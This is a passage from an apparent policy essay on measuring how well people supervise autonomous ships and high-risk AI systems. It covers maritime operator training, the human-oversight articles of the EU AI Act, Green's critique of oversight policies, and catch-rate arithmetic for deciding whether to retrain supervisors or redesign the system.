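The code is goal-based. It sets goals, functional requirements and expected performance for areas such as system design, remote operations and the human element, but does not prescribe one technical solution. This suits a field that ranges from small survey boats to cargo ships, but companies and regulators must still decide what evidence will show that a ship, or the people supervising it, meets a requirement. IMarEST wants the industry to trace each requirement to the evidence for it and to the organisation that accepts that evidence. For a requirement that someone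 can intervene safely, the evidence could include catch rates, unnecessary interventions and takeover times.

Kei (2026) also argues, in *MASS Momentum*, that the shipping industry has paid too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them. Kei says that there is no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation and that training has fallen behind the technology. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a company that inspects and certifies ships and could gain business from new certification standards, but the courses developed so far support the point about training.

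The University of South-Eastern Norway has held a pilot course for people who will monitor and control ships from shore, and it plans a full ten-day version. Candidates need a captain's and navigator's education and at least two years at sea in the past five, which is useful experience if they have to take control. They practise in simulators on models of real uncrewed vessels. The Norwegian Maritime Authority and the classification company DNV are helping to develop the competence framework. But the university's account of the pilot includes no standard for how many bad plans a candidate must catch or how many sound ones she must leave alone.

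Four European universities ran another pilot course in spring 2025. *Adapting Maritime Education for the Autonomous Era*, by Campos, Castells-Sanabra and colleagues, describes how they assessed it. Three online theory modules counted for 20% of the marks each, and a final group presentation and discussion counted for the remaining 40%. The course also had simulator sessions, with criteria for safe ship-handling, correct responses to dangerous situations and clear communication. A student could meet all of these criteria by taking over when the existing plan was good and then steering well. This is not a serious fault in an introductory elective that did not license anyone, but a licensing course that copied the assessment would not measure the central skill of judging when to take over.

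Official definitions also rely on experience. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support* quotes one from the International Maritime Organization's safety committee, in which a remote operator is a person "with recognised or certifiable experience". Experience is easy to document, but Veitch and colleagues' small comparison of navigators with gamers gives some reason to doubt that it can replace a test of supervision.

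### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU AI Act deal with the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The provider must also describe and assess these oversight measures in its technical documentation.

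Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

These duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for the main list of high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human-oversight requirements unchanged. The deadline for the remaining high-risk systems, those in products covered by other EU safety laws, moved to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give the EU more time.

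Neither article sets a test, a pass mark or a minimum catch rate. A provider could show that its system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias without showing that anyone presses the button when they should. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about automation bias did not reduce their omission errors. A deployer could offer a course certificate as proof of competence, but the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan gives reason to doubt such certificates.

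The law can reasonably leave out a minimum catch rate because it covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, and a rate that is adequate for one use would be reckless in another. Regulators and standards bodies could still require each organisation to state its catch rate, explain why that rate is acceptable and show how it was measured. The delay gives employers about a year to collect these results before the main deadline.

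### Retraining the supervisor or redesigning the system

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that retraining supervisors who score badly wrongly puts the burden on them. Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make matters worse, because a nominal overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

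Green would replace this reliance on individuals with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. On this view, a poor score is a reason to change the system, the division of work or the decision to use AI, and only sometimes a reason to retrain the person.

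Much of the evidence supports Green, since training cannot make up for too little time or a display that leaves out important information. Training is also often the cheaper choice for an employer, and it lets the employer say after an accident that the supervisor had passed a course.

Only testing can show that an oversight arrangement fails, and Green too calls for experiments before an agency adopts one. The same test can help show the cause. Suppose ten supervisors each judge the same 20 bad plans, and 40 of their 200 judgments are misses. If all ten missed the same four plans, the cause is probably the display, the time limit or something that nobody taught them. If two people missed all 20 plans, those two need training or a different job. In the first case, the employer can teach a few supervisors about the four plans and test them on similar ones. If they still miss the similar plans,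 the employer should redesign the system.

After redesigning a system to make fewer bad decisions, the employer has to test the supervisors again, because they may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. Suppose a system makes ten bad decisions in 1,000 and its supervisors catch 60%, so that four get through. Training that raises their catch rate to 75% would cut this to 2.5. A redesign that halves the number of bad decisions would cut it to two if supervisors still caught 60%. But if their catch rate fell to 50% because errors were rarer, 2.5 would get through, the same as with training.

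Testing answers Green's objection only if a bad result can stop the system from going into use. An employer that has already bought the system and dismissed the staff who did the work will be tempted to lower the pass mark. The employer should decide before the test what result would lead it to retrain people, redesign the system or abandon it, and give that decision to someone who does not depend on the system's launch.
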